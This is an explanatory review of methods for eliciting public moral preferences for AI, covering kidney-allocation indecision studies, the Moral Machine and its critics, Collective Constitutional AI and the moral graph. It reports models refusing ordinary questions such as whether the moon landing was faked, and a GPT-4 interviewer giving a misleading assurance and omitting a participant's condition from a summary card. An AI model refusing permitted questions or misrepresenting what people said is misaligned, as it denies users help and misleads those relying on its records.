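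The amounts of evidence in the table are invented, but the cutoffs come from one of their simulations. A respondent is indifferent if the two totals add up to less than 0.25. Otherwise, the respondent is in conflict if the totals differ by less than a quarter of their sum.

| Save | Or save | Evidence for each | Sum | Difference | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 strangers | Mother | 0.50 and 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.10 | Conflict |
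| Sandwich | Plastic bag | 0.10 and 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Indifference |
| Five strangers | One stranger | 0.50 and 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Clear choice |

A Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference, so it treats the choice about the mother and the choice about the sandwich alike. At the noise level in the simulations, it predicts that the respondent will choose the strangers, or the sandwich, 73% of the time. But a designer can settle the sandwich case in any convenient way, and should hesitate to settle the mother case without asking anyone.

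In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when people do not have to choose. They asked 15 questions about which of two patients should get a kidney. One group of 62 people could answer "flip a coin", while another group of 60 had to pick a patient.

| Group | More popular patient | Less popular patient | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip allowed | 581 | 74 | 275 |
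| Forced choice | 751 | 149 | – |

People chose the coin flip in 30% of answers. Discarding these answers leaves the more popular patient with 89% of the rest, while counting each as half a vote for each patient gives 77%. Neither matches the 83% under forced choice. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the answers that would have been coin flips went to the more popular patient when people had to choose. Undecided people therefore seem to have leaned the same way as everyone else, but less strongly.

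The coin option can also show that people consider a difference too small to decide the matter. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When forced to choose, participants overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the patient who drank less, but when they could flip a coin, most did. The forced choices alone would give these two patients very different Bradley-Terry scores.

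In a larger study, 132 people with the coin option and 132 without it each made 40 comparisons. The researchers used half of each person's answers to fit several explanations of indecision and the other half to test them. They excluded 26 people who never chose the coin. For 27% of the remaining 106, the best explanation was that they chose the coin when the patients seemed almost equally deserving, and for 21%, that they chose it when both patients seemed highly deserving. A neural network, which does not explain why people are undecided, predicted best for 28%.

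The explanation based on conflicting attributes was not the best fit for any participant's answers. This is only weak evidence against it, because the version tested was very strict: people could choose only if one patient was better in every respect. The results for individuals are also uncertain, because each person's model was fitted to just 20 answers. Still, they cast doubt on an assumption built into many models, that people are undecided only when two options are nearly equal.

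Flanigan and Si also went back to the transcripts of the 20 kidney interviews and found signs of indecision in 18 participants, 8 of whom showed them for at least two of the three pairs. These signs included expressions such as "probably" and "I guess", which people also use when they are fairly sure, so the figures may overstate how often people were undecided.

### What "I cannot decide" adds

To estimate the harm from forcing a choice, Flanigan and Si simulated people choosing among candidates with five attributes. They drew 40 sets of true weights at random, and a program estimated each set from forced pairwise choices. The program used a Bradley-Terry model, but the simulated people did not follow that model whenever they were in conflict or indifferent.

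| How the simulated person settled the matter | Average loss | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tossed a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Went by the most important attribute that favored one candidate clearly enough | 1.1% | 17% |
| Chose the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The losses measure how much worse the program's choices were than the best available ones, as a percentage of the range from best to worst. On average, its choices were almost as good as possible. But its estimates of the weights were off by 14–24% of the largest possible error, and in the least favorable cases it made serious mistakes. A designer who only wants good decisions in typical cases may find this acceptable, but one who plans to publish the weights as a statement of what people value should not.

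Allowing people to report indecision made learning faster. Suppose only two attributes matter, their weights add up to 1, and one candidate leads on the first while the other leads by the same amount on the second. Ignoring noise, a forced choice shows only whether the first attribute's weight is above or below 0.5. With the cutoff of a quarter, a report of conflict shows that the weight is between 0.375 and 0.625, a range half as wide.

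In one set of simulations with higher cutoffs of 0.4, a program that could use reports of indecision learned the weights quite accurately from about 25 questions. After 100 questions, its total error in the weights was 0.014, out of a maximum of 2. With forced choices, the error was 0.16, even though these simulated people always answered as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. When the program discarded undecided answers, the error was 0.34, because the remaining answers were not a fair sample.

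Distinguishing conflict from indifference barely affected the speed of learning, so a single "I cannot decide" button would be enough for that purpose. Forced choices did better only when the simulated people were undecided about most questions, and only because they could still answer as the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

The simulations cannot show whether real people have stable weights, because the researchers gave their simulated people stable weights. The simulated people also reported their indecision accurately, while survey respondents might press the button to avoid thinking. The program chose the most informative question each time, and Flanigan and Si expect a smaller benefit when researchers choose questions at random. Every simulated priority concerned one case at a time, so the results do not show that the button would help the cousin who wants equality.

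Language models have trouble expressing indecision in the right cases. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports that additional training made models agree more with people and express indecision more often, but did not fix this problem.

### Deciding between options that cannot be ranked

Some philosophers think that a person who cannot choose may be responding correctly to the options. They call two options incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives Joseph Raz's example of a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it does not seem to be.

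The same test works for the trolley case. For someone torn between saving 1,000 strangers and saving their mother, adding one more stranger would hardly settle the matter. If the two options had been exactly equal in value, one more life should have been enough to decide it.

Others reject this conclusion. One career may be better even if we don't know which. John Broome and others argue that the comparison is vague, just as it can be unclear whether a man with thinning hair is bald. The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, holds that such options are comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Surveys cannot settle this dispute, because people would hesitate whichever view is right.

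Raz also argues that some comparisons are objectionable in themselves. People feel indignant when offered money to leave their spouse for a month, and Raz thinks that refusing to weigh companionship against money is part of being capable of companionship. A respondent might similarly refuse to say how many strangers' lives equal their mother's, and an "I cannot decide" button would record this refusal the same way as doubt.

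Ordinary AI systems are poorly suited to such choices. A system that gives each option a single score always finds either a winner or an exact tie. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) argues that agents designed to pursue several objectives at once also cannot identify incommensurable options. Chang wants machines to recognize when options are on a par and ask a human for input. According to the Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*, Chang's research team is developing tools to do this.

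A system has to decide even when people cannot. A hospital with one donated kidney and two patients must choose between them, because leaving the kidney unused while people deliberate is worse than giving it to either. The economist Amartya Sen's account of maximization makes this less troubling, since it requires only that no other option be better than the chosen one. When the two patients' claims are incommensurable, giving the kidney to either is therefore justified.

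This still leaves open how to pick one. Chang accepts a coin flip when a choice is uncertain or the options cannot be compared at all, but not when they are on a par, when in Chang's view people should commit to one. Many participants in the study by McElfresh and colleagues were happy to flip a coin. Choosing who gets a kidney may differ from choosing a career, because a coin flip gives both patients an equal chance, while a person owes nothing to the career they reject.

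If either option is acceptable, a system that chooses afresh each time can also make things steadily worse. Raz's musician could switch to a slightly worse legal career and then to a musical career slightly worse than the first. Each switch looks justified, but the musician ends up worse off. Broome's answer is to stick with the earlier choice unless one is prepared to disown it. For an AI system, this would mean recording how people settled a hard choice, applying the same answer to similar cases, and changing it only when they decide it was wrong.

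## The Moral Machine: a worldwide sample of volunteers

In June 2016, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors what a self-driving car should do when it cannot avoid killing someone. Visitors could not answer that they were undecided, or that the car should ignore who the victims were. The site went viral, and *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from volunteers in 233 countries and territories. Later experiments suggest that some of the preferences these volunteers showed largely disappear when people can ask for equal treatment, though the preference for saving the young partly remains.

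### The dilemmas

In every dilemma, a car's brakes fail. One group dies if the car stays on course, and another group dies if it swerves. Each group has one to five characters drawn from 20 types, including a girl, an elderly man, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog.

A session consists of 13 dilemmas. Twelve test the characters' species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status, with two dilemmas for each attribute. The thirteenth is completely random. The program also varies whether the car must swerve to spare a group, whether a group is inside the car or crossing the road, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally. That makes nine factors and about 26 million possible dilemmas. Hardly anyone would see the same dilemma twice, so the data provide little evidence about whether people would give the same answer again.

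Some of the labels are broader than what the site tested. The result for "higher status" comes from dilemmas that set business executives against homeless people. The dilemmas about number compare a group with an identical group plus one to four extra characters.

### How conjoint analysis isolates one effect

Because several things differ between the two groups, a single choice does not show which difference mattered. Conjoint analysis, which He and colleagues also used for data-sharing schemes, solves this by averaging over many randomly varied cases. Suppose people judge 400 dilemmas that set a younger group against an older one:

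| To spare the young, the car must | Dilemmas | Young spared | Old spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 200 | 140 | 60 |
| Stay on course | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| Total | 400 | 300 | 100 |

People spare the young 75% of the time and the old 25% of the time, so the average effect of being young is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. In the same answers, people choose to stay on course 60 + 160 = 220 times, or 55% of the time, and to swerve 45% of the time, so the average effect of staying on course is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10.

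The two effects stay separate because sparing the young requires swerving in exactly half the dilemmas. If sparing them required swerving in only 100 of the 400 dilemmas, the young would survive 70 + 240 = 310 times, and the effect would rise to 0.55. The extra 0.05 would come from the preference for staying on course. Random assignment prevents this imbalance. The site deliberately showed some combinations more often than others, and Awad and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this.

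Each age dilemma made people choose whether to spare a younger group or an older one. They spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time and the older group about 25.5%, a difference of 0.49, which is the actual effect of age.

An average effect does not show how many people hold a preference. If 49% of people always spared the young and the other 51% ignored age, the young would survive 49% + 25.5% = 74.5% of the time. The result would be the same if everyone spared the young in about three cases out of four.

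The size of an effect also depends on which groups the site compares. If half the age dilemmas had set two young groups or two old groups against each other, a group of either age would have survived half the time in those dilemmas. The overall survival rate of young groups would fall to (74.5% + 50%) / 2 = 62.25%, the rate for old groups would rise to 37.75%, and the effect would be about 0.245. Awad and colleagues note that adding such dilemmas would roughly halve the effects of age, gender, fitness, status and species but increase the effects of staying on course and crossing legally. The nine effects therefore rank the factors only within this design.

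### The strongest preferences and the three groups of countries

People most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They had a weaker preference for sparing pedestrians who cross legally, and still weaker preferences for sparing people with higher status, fit people and women. Their weakest preferences were for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course. Staying on course had an effect of only 0.06, so people chose it about 53% of the time.

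Awad and colleagues also compared single characters with an ordinary adult. A girl's chance of survival was 15 percentage points higher and a cat's was 16 points lower. A criminal was less likely to survive than a dog, which is hard to reconcile with the general preference for humans over pets.

In an optional survey, 492,921 people reported their age, gender, education, income, politics and religion. None of these traits reversed a preference on average. For example, both men and women preferred to spare women, but women had a stronger preference.

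To compare countries, the researchers calculated all nine effects for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. They then expressed each effect in standard deviations from the average country and used a program to group countries with similar results.

| Cluster | Examples | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America, much of Europe | Closer to the Eastern cluster on sparing humans over pets |
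| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia | Weaker preference for the young and for higher status |
| Southern | Latin America, France and its overseas territories | Stronger preference for the young, women, fit people and higher status; weaker preference for humans over pets |

Because every effect is measured in standard deviations, a small disagreement about swerving influences the clusters as much as a large one about age. Some countries' figures are also imprecise. If 101 people each finish one session, they judge about 200 age dilemmas, so the standard error of their country's age effect is at least 0.06.

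The broad pattern is probably real, however, because it matches other data. The more a country's culture differs from that of the United States in the World Values Survey, the more its respondents' answers tend to differ from Americans' answers (correlation 0.49). People in more unequal countries showed a stronger preference for sparing higher-status people, and people in countries with weaker legal institutions were more lenient toward jaywalkers.

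### Turning the answers into a voting system

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used an earlier part of the data to build a program that decides what the car should do. The team, which included some of the website's creators, had 18,254,285 choices from 1,303,778 people, whom they call voters. They intended the program as a last resort, for when the car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law does not settle it.

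First, the researchers fitted a model to each voter. Each model scores an option as a weighted sum of 23 features plus a normally distributed random error, as in Thurstone's model. The features include the number of girls or doctors who would die and whether they are crossing legally.

A car has no time to run 1.3 million models in an emergency, so the researchers averaged the voters' weights into one summary model. When a new dilemma arises, the program scores each option with the average weights and picks the highest-scoring one.

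Noothigattu and colleagues prove that this final step gives the same result as a vote. If the voters' preferences follow the summary model, the option with the highest score wins or ties for first place under the Borda count, the Copeland rule and any other rule that meets a few mild conditions. The majority cycles that trouble other attempts at aggregation also cannot occur. These guarantees are limited because the summary model assumes that all voters share the same weights and differ only by random error. Averaging the weights has already removed the real disagreements by this point.

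Averaging can also change who wins. Take three voters and two options:

| Voter | Score of A minus score of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 84% |
| Second | 1 | 84% |
| Third | −3 | 0.1% |
| Average | −0.33 | 56% |

If each voter's own model is used to cast a vote, A wins with 56% on average. The summary model selects B because the third voter's extreme score outweighs the other two scores.

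Such reversals were rare in practice. On 3,000 test dilemmas, the summary model agreed with a vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time when there were two options and 95.1% when there were ten. The summary model therefore closely approximates that vote, but Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test whether the program decides as the actual voters would have wanted, because nobody knows what those voters would choose in a new dilemma.

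The models of individual voters are weaker because each voter made only about 14 choices on average, too few to determine 23 weights. In a simulation with ten features, the method picked the right winner 84.3% of the time with 30 choices per voter and 92.4% of the time with 100. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the error to cancel out across voters. They also point to later work that improved predictions by assuming that voters' weights come from a common distribution, so that each person's answers help to estimate everyone else's.

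Some of the same researchers applied the method to a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food, with a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees as the voters. Many answered as many as 100 questions, and models of their preferences predicted about 90% of their choices. Their answers seem a better basis for a decision procedure than 14 clicks from each of a million visitors, because they knew the problem well and had time to think about it.

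### Who volunteered, and what reweighting can repair

The Moral Machine's visitors selected themselves. About 70% of those who gave their details were men, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. The large sample does not correct for this self-selection. The standard error of the age effect is only 0.0008, but it measures chance error, not differences between visitors and everyone else.

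Reweighting can correct part of the imbalance by counting underrepresented people more heavily. Suppose an effect is 0.10 among men and 0.20 among women. In a sample that is 70% male, the overall effect is 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.13. Weighting men and women equally raises it to 0.15.

Awad and colleagues did a more detailed version for the United States. They sorted respondents into 300 cells by age, gender, income and education, and weighted each cell by its share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Twenty of the cells, covering less than 4% of the population, had no respondents. Apart from the preference for sparing pedestrians, the effects barely changed, and the five strongest stayed in the same order.

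This is reassuring about age and gender, but it assumes that visitors resemble other people in the same demographic group. A retired woman who seeks out a website about fatal self-driving car crashes may be unlike most retired women. Awad and colleagues concede this, and they did not repeat the analysis for other countries.

Reweighting also cannot determine how much each country should count. Equal weights would give Luxembourg as much influence as India, weighting by population would favor the largest countries, and using the raw data gives more influence to countries where the site was popular. Awad and colleagues consider each option defensible but open to criticism. A similar choice reversed the result in the European data on religion and permissiveness.

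"The Moral Machine Experiment" also defends its sample by arguing that the site's visitors resemble the people most interested in driverless cars, who are likely to buy them first. That would matter to a manufacturer, but driverless cars also endanger pedestrians who have no interest in the technology.

The best evidence that self-selection did not create the main results comes from critics of the experiment. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) gave simplified versions of the dilemmas to American and British samples that roughly matched the population on age, gender and ethnicity. When people had to choose which of two groups to spare, the results closely matched the Moral Machine's. At least in these two countries, then, how the site asked its questions is a more serious concern than who answered them.

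### Certain deaths

The site presents every death as certain and every character as correctly identified. A real car would have only probabilities, and its decisions would usually distribute risk rather than determine who dies. Suppose that swerving has a 20% chance of killing one cyclist, while braking in a straight line has a 5% chance of killing each of three passengers. On average, swerving causes 0.20 deaths and braking 0.15. Someone who always spares the larger group on the website might accept this calculation, or might object to putting so much of the risk on one person. Researchers cannot tell from the Moral Machine data which view such a person holds.

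Awad and colleagues agree that certainty is unrealistic and say they needed to assume it to keep the study manageable. They argue that society needs an agreed answer to such dilemmas even if they are extremely rare. This is a fair reply to the complaint about rarity, but it does not address uncertainty, which also affects common situations. Noothigattu and colleagues also list the missing probabilities and degrees of harm among the limitations of their voting system.

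Awad and colleagues add that opinions may change once driverless cars have killed identifiable people, and they see their data as a baseline for measuring any change.

### Forced choices between kinds of people

Bigman and Gray's main objection is that a visitor who wants the car to ignore gender still has to kill either the men or the women. They randomly assigned participants to get either the usual two options or those two plus a third, to treat both lives equally. With only the usual options, 87.7% saved women over men, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was available. Equal treatment was the most common answer for every attribute except the number of people, where most participants still wanted to save more lives.

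In the first of two follow-up studies, the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender, fitness and status, but for lawfulness, 53.1% preferred to spare people who obey the law. In the second study, 89.9% preferred a car that considers only features of the situation, such as the number of lives, to one that also considers age, gender and status.

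Awad and colleagues, in their *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), object that the original third option, "treat equally", does not mention killing, while the other two do. They argue that it would be just as accurate to say the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". They point out that support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions when Bigman and Gray used the less flattering wording.

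They also argue that visitors who wanted the car to ignore age could have ignored it in their own choices, and that if millions had done so, the effect of age would have disappeared. But it would disappear only if nearly everyone ignored age, or if the remaining visitors were evenly split between sparing the young and sparing the old. As the earlier arithmetic shows, the site would have recorded an effect of 0.49 if 51% of visitors had ignored age and the rest had always spared the young.

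Their strongest evidence comes from an optional page of sliders after the 13 dilemmas. For each of the nine factors, visitors could move a slider toward either side or leave it in the middle for equal treatment. Among the 585,531 visitors who used the page, the most common position favored one side for species, number, age and lawfulness. The most common position was equal treatment for gender, fitness, staying on course and protecting pedestrians, which all had small effects in the dilemmas. Only social status showed a clear mismatch, because visitors favored executives in the dilemmas but chose equal treatment on the slider.

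This supports the preference for the young, but it is weaker evidence than the numbers make it seem, because each slider started at a position the program had estimated from the visitor's own forced choices. Almost everyone moved at least one slider, but only about a third moved the slider for one of the nine factors. Awad and colleagues found similar results among the people who moved a given slider, but the starting position may have influenced those people too.

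In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) tried to improve the third option. They argued that "equal treatment" rules out using personal features but doesn't specify what the car should do instead. They therefore described three concrete rules: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. Each of 102 people judged all three rules in dilemmas about age, gender and status.

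| Attribute | "Treat equally" | "Without considering personal features" | A concrete impartial rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 97.9% | 92.6% | 89.5% |
| Status | – | 84.7% | 73.5% |
| Age | 77.3% | 61.1% | 41.2% |

The first two columns come from Bigman and Gray's studies and the last from Paulo and colleagues. Support for impartiality falls as the wording becomes more concrete, though it falls much less for gender than for age. When offered a concrete rule, 59% wanted the car to save the child rather than the elderly person. The latest sample is small, and the three columns differ in more than their wording, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Even so, the preference for women in the Moral Machine results seems to come mostly from the forced choice, while the preference for the young seems partly genuine.

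Averaged over the three attributes, people chose the impartial option 76% of the time when it meant staying on course, 67% when it meant choosing at random and 61% when it meant alternating. Staying on course is impartial, but it does not give the potential victims an equal chance, because whoever is in front of the car dies. A designer who knows only that people want "equality" would therefore not know which rule to program.

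### The German ban on weighing personal features

Before the Moral Machine results appeared, a commission appointed by Germany's transport minister had set out rules for automated driving in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (BMVI, 2017). One rule gives human life priority over animal life. Another, quoted in iMOVE Australia's summary, forbids distinguishing between people by "age, gender, physical or mental constitution" in unavoidable accidents.

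The German government included this ban in its 2021 bill on autonomous driving, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2021). The bill requires driverless vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system that puts human life first. If the system cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it must not weigh their lives by personal characteristics. The law took effect in July 2021.

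| Moral Machine preference | German commission |
|---|---|
| Humans over pets | Agrees |
| More lives over fewer | Leaves the possibility open |
| Young over old | Forbids it |
| Women over men, fit over unfit | Forbids it |

Awad and colleagues see a clear clash over age. They warn that a government that gives children no special status will have to explain why, and will face a backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child, though they do not think policymakers must follow the public. On gender and fitness, by contrast, the later experiments suggest that most people agree with the ban. The forced choices alone would have made German law look much less popular than it probably is.

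Lawfulness is harder to classify. Bigman and Gray count it as a personal feature, but crossing on a red light is something a person does, and lawfulness is not on the commission's list.

The voting system would need changes to comply with the German rules, since its 23 features include the victims' age, gender and fitness. Noothigattu and colleagues accept that using gender or profession to decide who lives is contentious, and want later versions to apply legal and ethical principles before any vote. The simplest change would be to remove the forbidden features, but voters saw them when they answered, so the researchers would have to refit the models and, ideally, ask people new questions.

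### Testing language models against the old answers

Several recent studies use the Moral Machine to evaluate language models. *SimBench* (2025) tests whether models can predict the responses, grouped by country, of the 492,921 visitors who completed the survey. It instructs the model to act as a user of the website, which describes the respondents more accurately than asking it to speak for a country's population. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) gives models different personas and measures their preferences on the same nine factors.

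Other studies treat the visitors' answers as a standard for models to meet. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) compares specially trained models with the overall human results. Untrained models often refused to answer the dilemmas. Their refusals could reflect safety training, but the website never gave its human visitors the option to refuse.

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) presents models with 10,000 dilemmas, calculates the nine average effects for each model, and measures their distance from the human effects as the square root of the sum of the nine squared differences. A model that matches the human results on eight factors but ignores age, as German law requires of cars, has a distance of √(0.49²) = 0.49, while a model that also matches the human preference for the young scores a perfect 0. *Moral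 Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) had already objected that such benchmarks use survey data as a substitute for moral facts. Given Bigman and Gray's results, the benchmark may not even represent what the public wants for attributes such as gender.

*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) applies the country results to robots that must decide whom to help in serious but non-fatal situations. It uses scores from the Moral Machine website, which scales them from 0 for the weakest preference among 117 countries to 1 for the strongest. The United States scores 0.68 on saving more people, Mexico 0.53, China 0.21 and Japan 0.00. Japan's zero means that its respondents had the weakest preference of the 117 countries, not that they were indifferent to the number of deaths. A robot designer who used the scores as weights would wrongly treat Japanese respondents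 as indifferent, and would also assume that views about fatal car crashes apply when nobody dies.

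## Public input on how language models should behave

A kidney exchange makes one kind of decision, so researchers can show people the cases it will face. But an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude answers questions about homework, abortion, taxes and conspiracy theories, and nobody can list every conflict between values that will come up. Researchers have asked the public for general principles, the considerations behind good advice, and judgments on sample responses. None of these projects has yet produced a ranking of values that a model demonstrably follows.

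### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, trains its models partly with a method called Constitutional AI. A language model compares two responses and chooses the one that better fits a written principle, and many of these choices are used as training data in place of choices by human raters. The list of principles is called the model's constitution. Anthropic's staff wrote the standard constitution, drawing on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

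In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried writing a constitution with the public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes the experiment. The two organizations recruited 1,002 American adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and region. They excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because pilot studies without this filter had produced poor data.

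Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples and required 30 votes before anyone could add a new one. People contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and requests that could not be met through a constitution, such as reporting illegal activity, which left 275 statements.

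To choose among these, they used a measure called group-aware consensus. A program sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. A statement's score is the share of one group that agreed with it, multiplied by the share of the other group that agreed. In this invented example, one group contains 80% of the participants:

| Statement | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | Everyone | Consensus score |
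|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 60% | 88% | 0.57 |
| Second | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |

The second statement scores higher even though slightly fewer people support it, because neither group has many dissenters. A "pass" vote lowers the score as much as a "disagree" vote.

Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, which put the cutoff at 0.723. They matched the number of ideas in the standard constitution to make the two constitutions comparable and to avoid training problems, and they accept that other cutoffs would have been defensible. Statements averaged about 140 votes each. If these came equally from both groups, a score near the cutoff has a chance error of roughly 0.05, so some statements were included or excluded by chance.

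Next, three researchers merged similar statements so that an idea would not gain influence because several people had submitted it. The standard constitution, by contrast, uses the word "harmless" six times. Finally, they reworded each statement as an instruction, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This changes the meaning, since people who want an assistant to be respectful may not want it to be as respectful as possible if that makes it less frank.

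Huang and colleagues did not rank or weight the principles in the public constitution, though they think some probably matter more to people than others. They left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

### How the public model differed

The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlap, but the public one puts more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities.

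| Test | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo rating) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness (Elo rating) | 0 | 22 |

Elo ratings come from chess and are Bradley-Terry scores on a different scale. A gap of 22 points means that raters would prefer the standard model about 53% of the time, which is barely distinguishable from a tie. (The paper's table labels this rating "harmfulness", but its text treats a higher rating as better.)

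The clearest difference was in a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question lacks the information needed to answer it. The public model showed less bias in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement for disability. This fits the emphasis of its constitution. But the experiment had only one model per constitution, so it cannot show how much two models trained on the same principles would differ.

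The public model was also 2 to 3 percentage points worse at reflecting Americans' political opinions, for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues believe this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. That makes sense, since the participants had asked for an impartial assistant. The public model was more willing to answer factual questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

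These examples suggest that the constitution influenced the model, but Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles.

### What people mean by "truthful"

Participants mostly agreed with one another about the statements. On the median statement, the share who agreed and the share who disagreed were 75 percentage points apart. Huang and colleagues see this as a sign of common ground that could cross partisan divides. But people who endorse the same general statement can still want different behavior from a model.

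*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) looked for such differences in 1,500 open answers from English-speaking crowdworkers, who each wrote a few sentences instructing an AI model how to behave. The PRISM-X study later asked people to confirm descriptions of this kind. One researcher classified all 1,500 answers using a list of values adapted from ValueCompass, the framework Shen and colleagues used in their seven-country survey.

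| Behavior | Asked for it | Mixed or unclear | Opposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being truthful | 729 | 0 | 0 |
| Being friendly and caring | 348 | 8 | 6 |
| Keeping people safe | 319 | 10 | 0 |
| Seeming human | 131 | 22 | 76 |
| Having guardrails on content | 106 | 18 | 38 |
| Protecting privacy | 30 | 7 | 4 |
| Influencing the user | 12 | 5 | 265 |

Truthfulness was the only value that more than a quarter of respondents requested, and nobody opposed it. Most of those who requested it asked only for facts or accuracy, but the rest differed on how an assistant should get at the truth. Some wanted it to present all sides and let them decide, some wanted expert consensus or peer-reviewed sources, and some wanted unpopular views that they felt others were suppressing. A model that follows expert consensus on vaccines would disappoint the last group.

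Respondents also attached conditions to their requests. One wanted an assistant that sounds human only if the user asks it to. A vote for or against "human-like" responses would not record that condition.

Only 2% asked for privacy, which ranked at or near the top in several surveys that gave people a list. Shen and colleagues found a similar contrast when they asked open questions. The low figure here may also reflect the subject, because the earlier surveys were mostly about systems that process personal data and this question was about a chatbot's character.

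The exact percentages depend on who classified the answers. A second researcher independently classified a tenth of them, and the two researchers' agreement score was 0.49, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They differed over categories such as helpfulness and friendliness. The split over human-like behavior is too wide to be explained by these disagreements, but small differences between categories mean little.

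Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale conclude that training on pairwise choices is unlikely to capture what people want. They did not train a model to test this, but the theorems on pairwise data support part of their argument. They checked 50 of the participants' conversations with language models. Of the 12 responses that made factual claims, 9 contained an error, and in two cases the user chose the response with the most errors. Even someone who sincerely puts truthfulness first can train a model to be less truthful if they do not notice its mistakes.

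### The moral graph

A more specific description of each value might avoid some of these misunderstandings. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman's *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that many statements from the public constitution project, such as "The AI should be fun", are too vague to guide a model. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, it defines values more narrowly, as criteria that people use to make choices and that are not merely a means to something else. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend will check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion reflects what the person cares about.

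To find such criteria, a chatbot built on GPT-4 interviewed 500 Americans who resembled the population in age, sex and politics. Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT and discussed what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. The questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son refuses to do homework, and someone asking what weapons the January 6 rioters used. The chatbot asked about similar choices in the participant's own life and what they had paid attention to. It then summarized the answers on a "values card", which has a title and a short list of things to attend to. Two people who both say "honesty" can get different cards if, for example, one attends to the limits of the evidence and the other to whether their words feel authentic.

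The interview produced a card for 97% of participants, but this doesn't show that the cards match what they believe. In the one full transcript that Klingefjord and colleagues publish, a participant begins by calling abortion murder and ends with a card about helping users follow their religious beliefs. The participant objects that the card should apply only to Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate the participant's own. The chatbot replies that the card would not guide interactions with all users. It asks for approval again, gets a "no", asks once more and accepts "Yes but only with fellow Christians."

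The published card does not include that restriction. The chatbot's assurance was also misleading, because the method combines everyone's cards into one guide for training a model that many people will use.

### How judgments of wisdom form a graph

Klingefjord and colleagues next had to decide which values should guide the model in which context. They asked people which of two values was wiser, rather than which they preferred. By their definition, a new value is wiser than an old one in a given context if someone who learns to choose by the new value no longer needs the old one. The new value might clarify what the old one was really about, or balance it with another concern.

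In the homework case, participants judged that a parent who moves from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity has become wiser. Both values aim at a sense of achievement, but igniting curiosity seems to serve that aim better. Participants did not rank curiosity against a healthy family environment, because a parent who moves between those two has started to care about something else rather than understood the same thing better. In a preference survey, people would have had to choose between them.

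Participants compared the cards indirectly, by reading short stories GPT-4 wrote about an imaginary person who moves from one value to another. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting "moral graph" has 85 values and 100 arrows.

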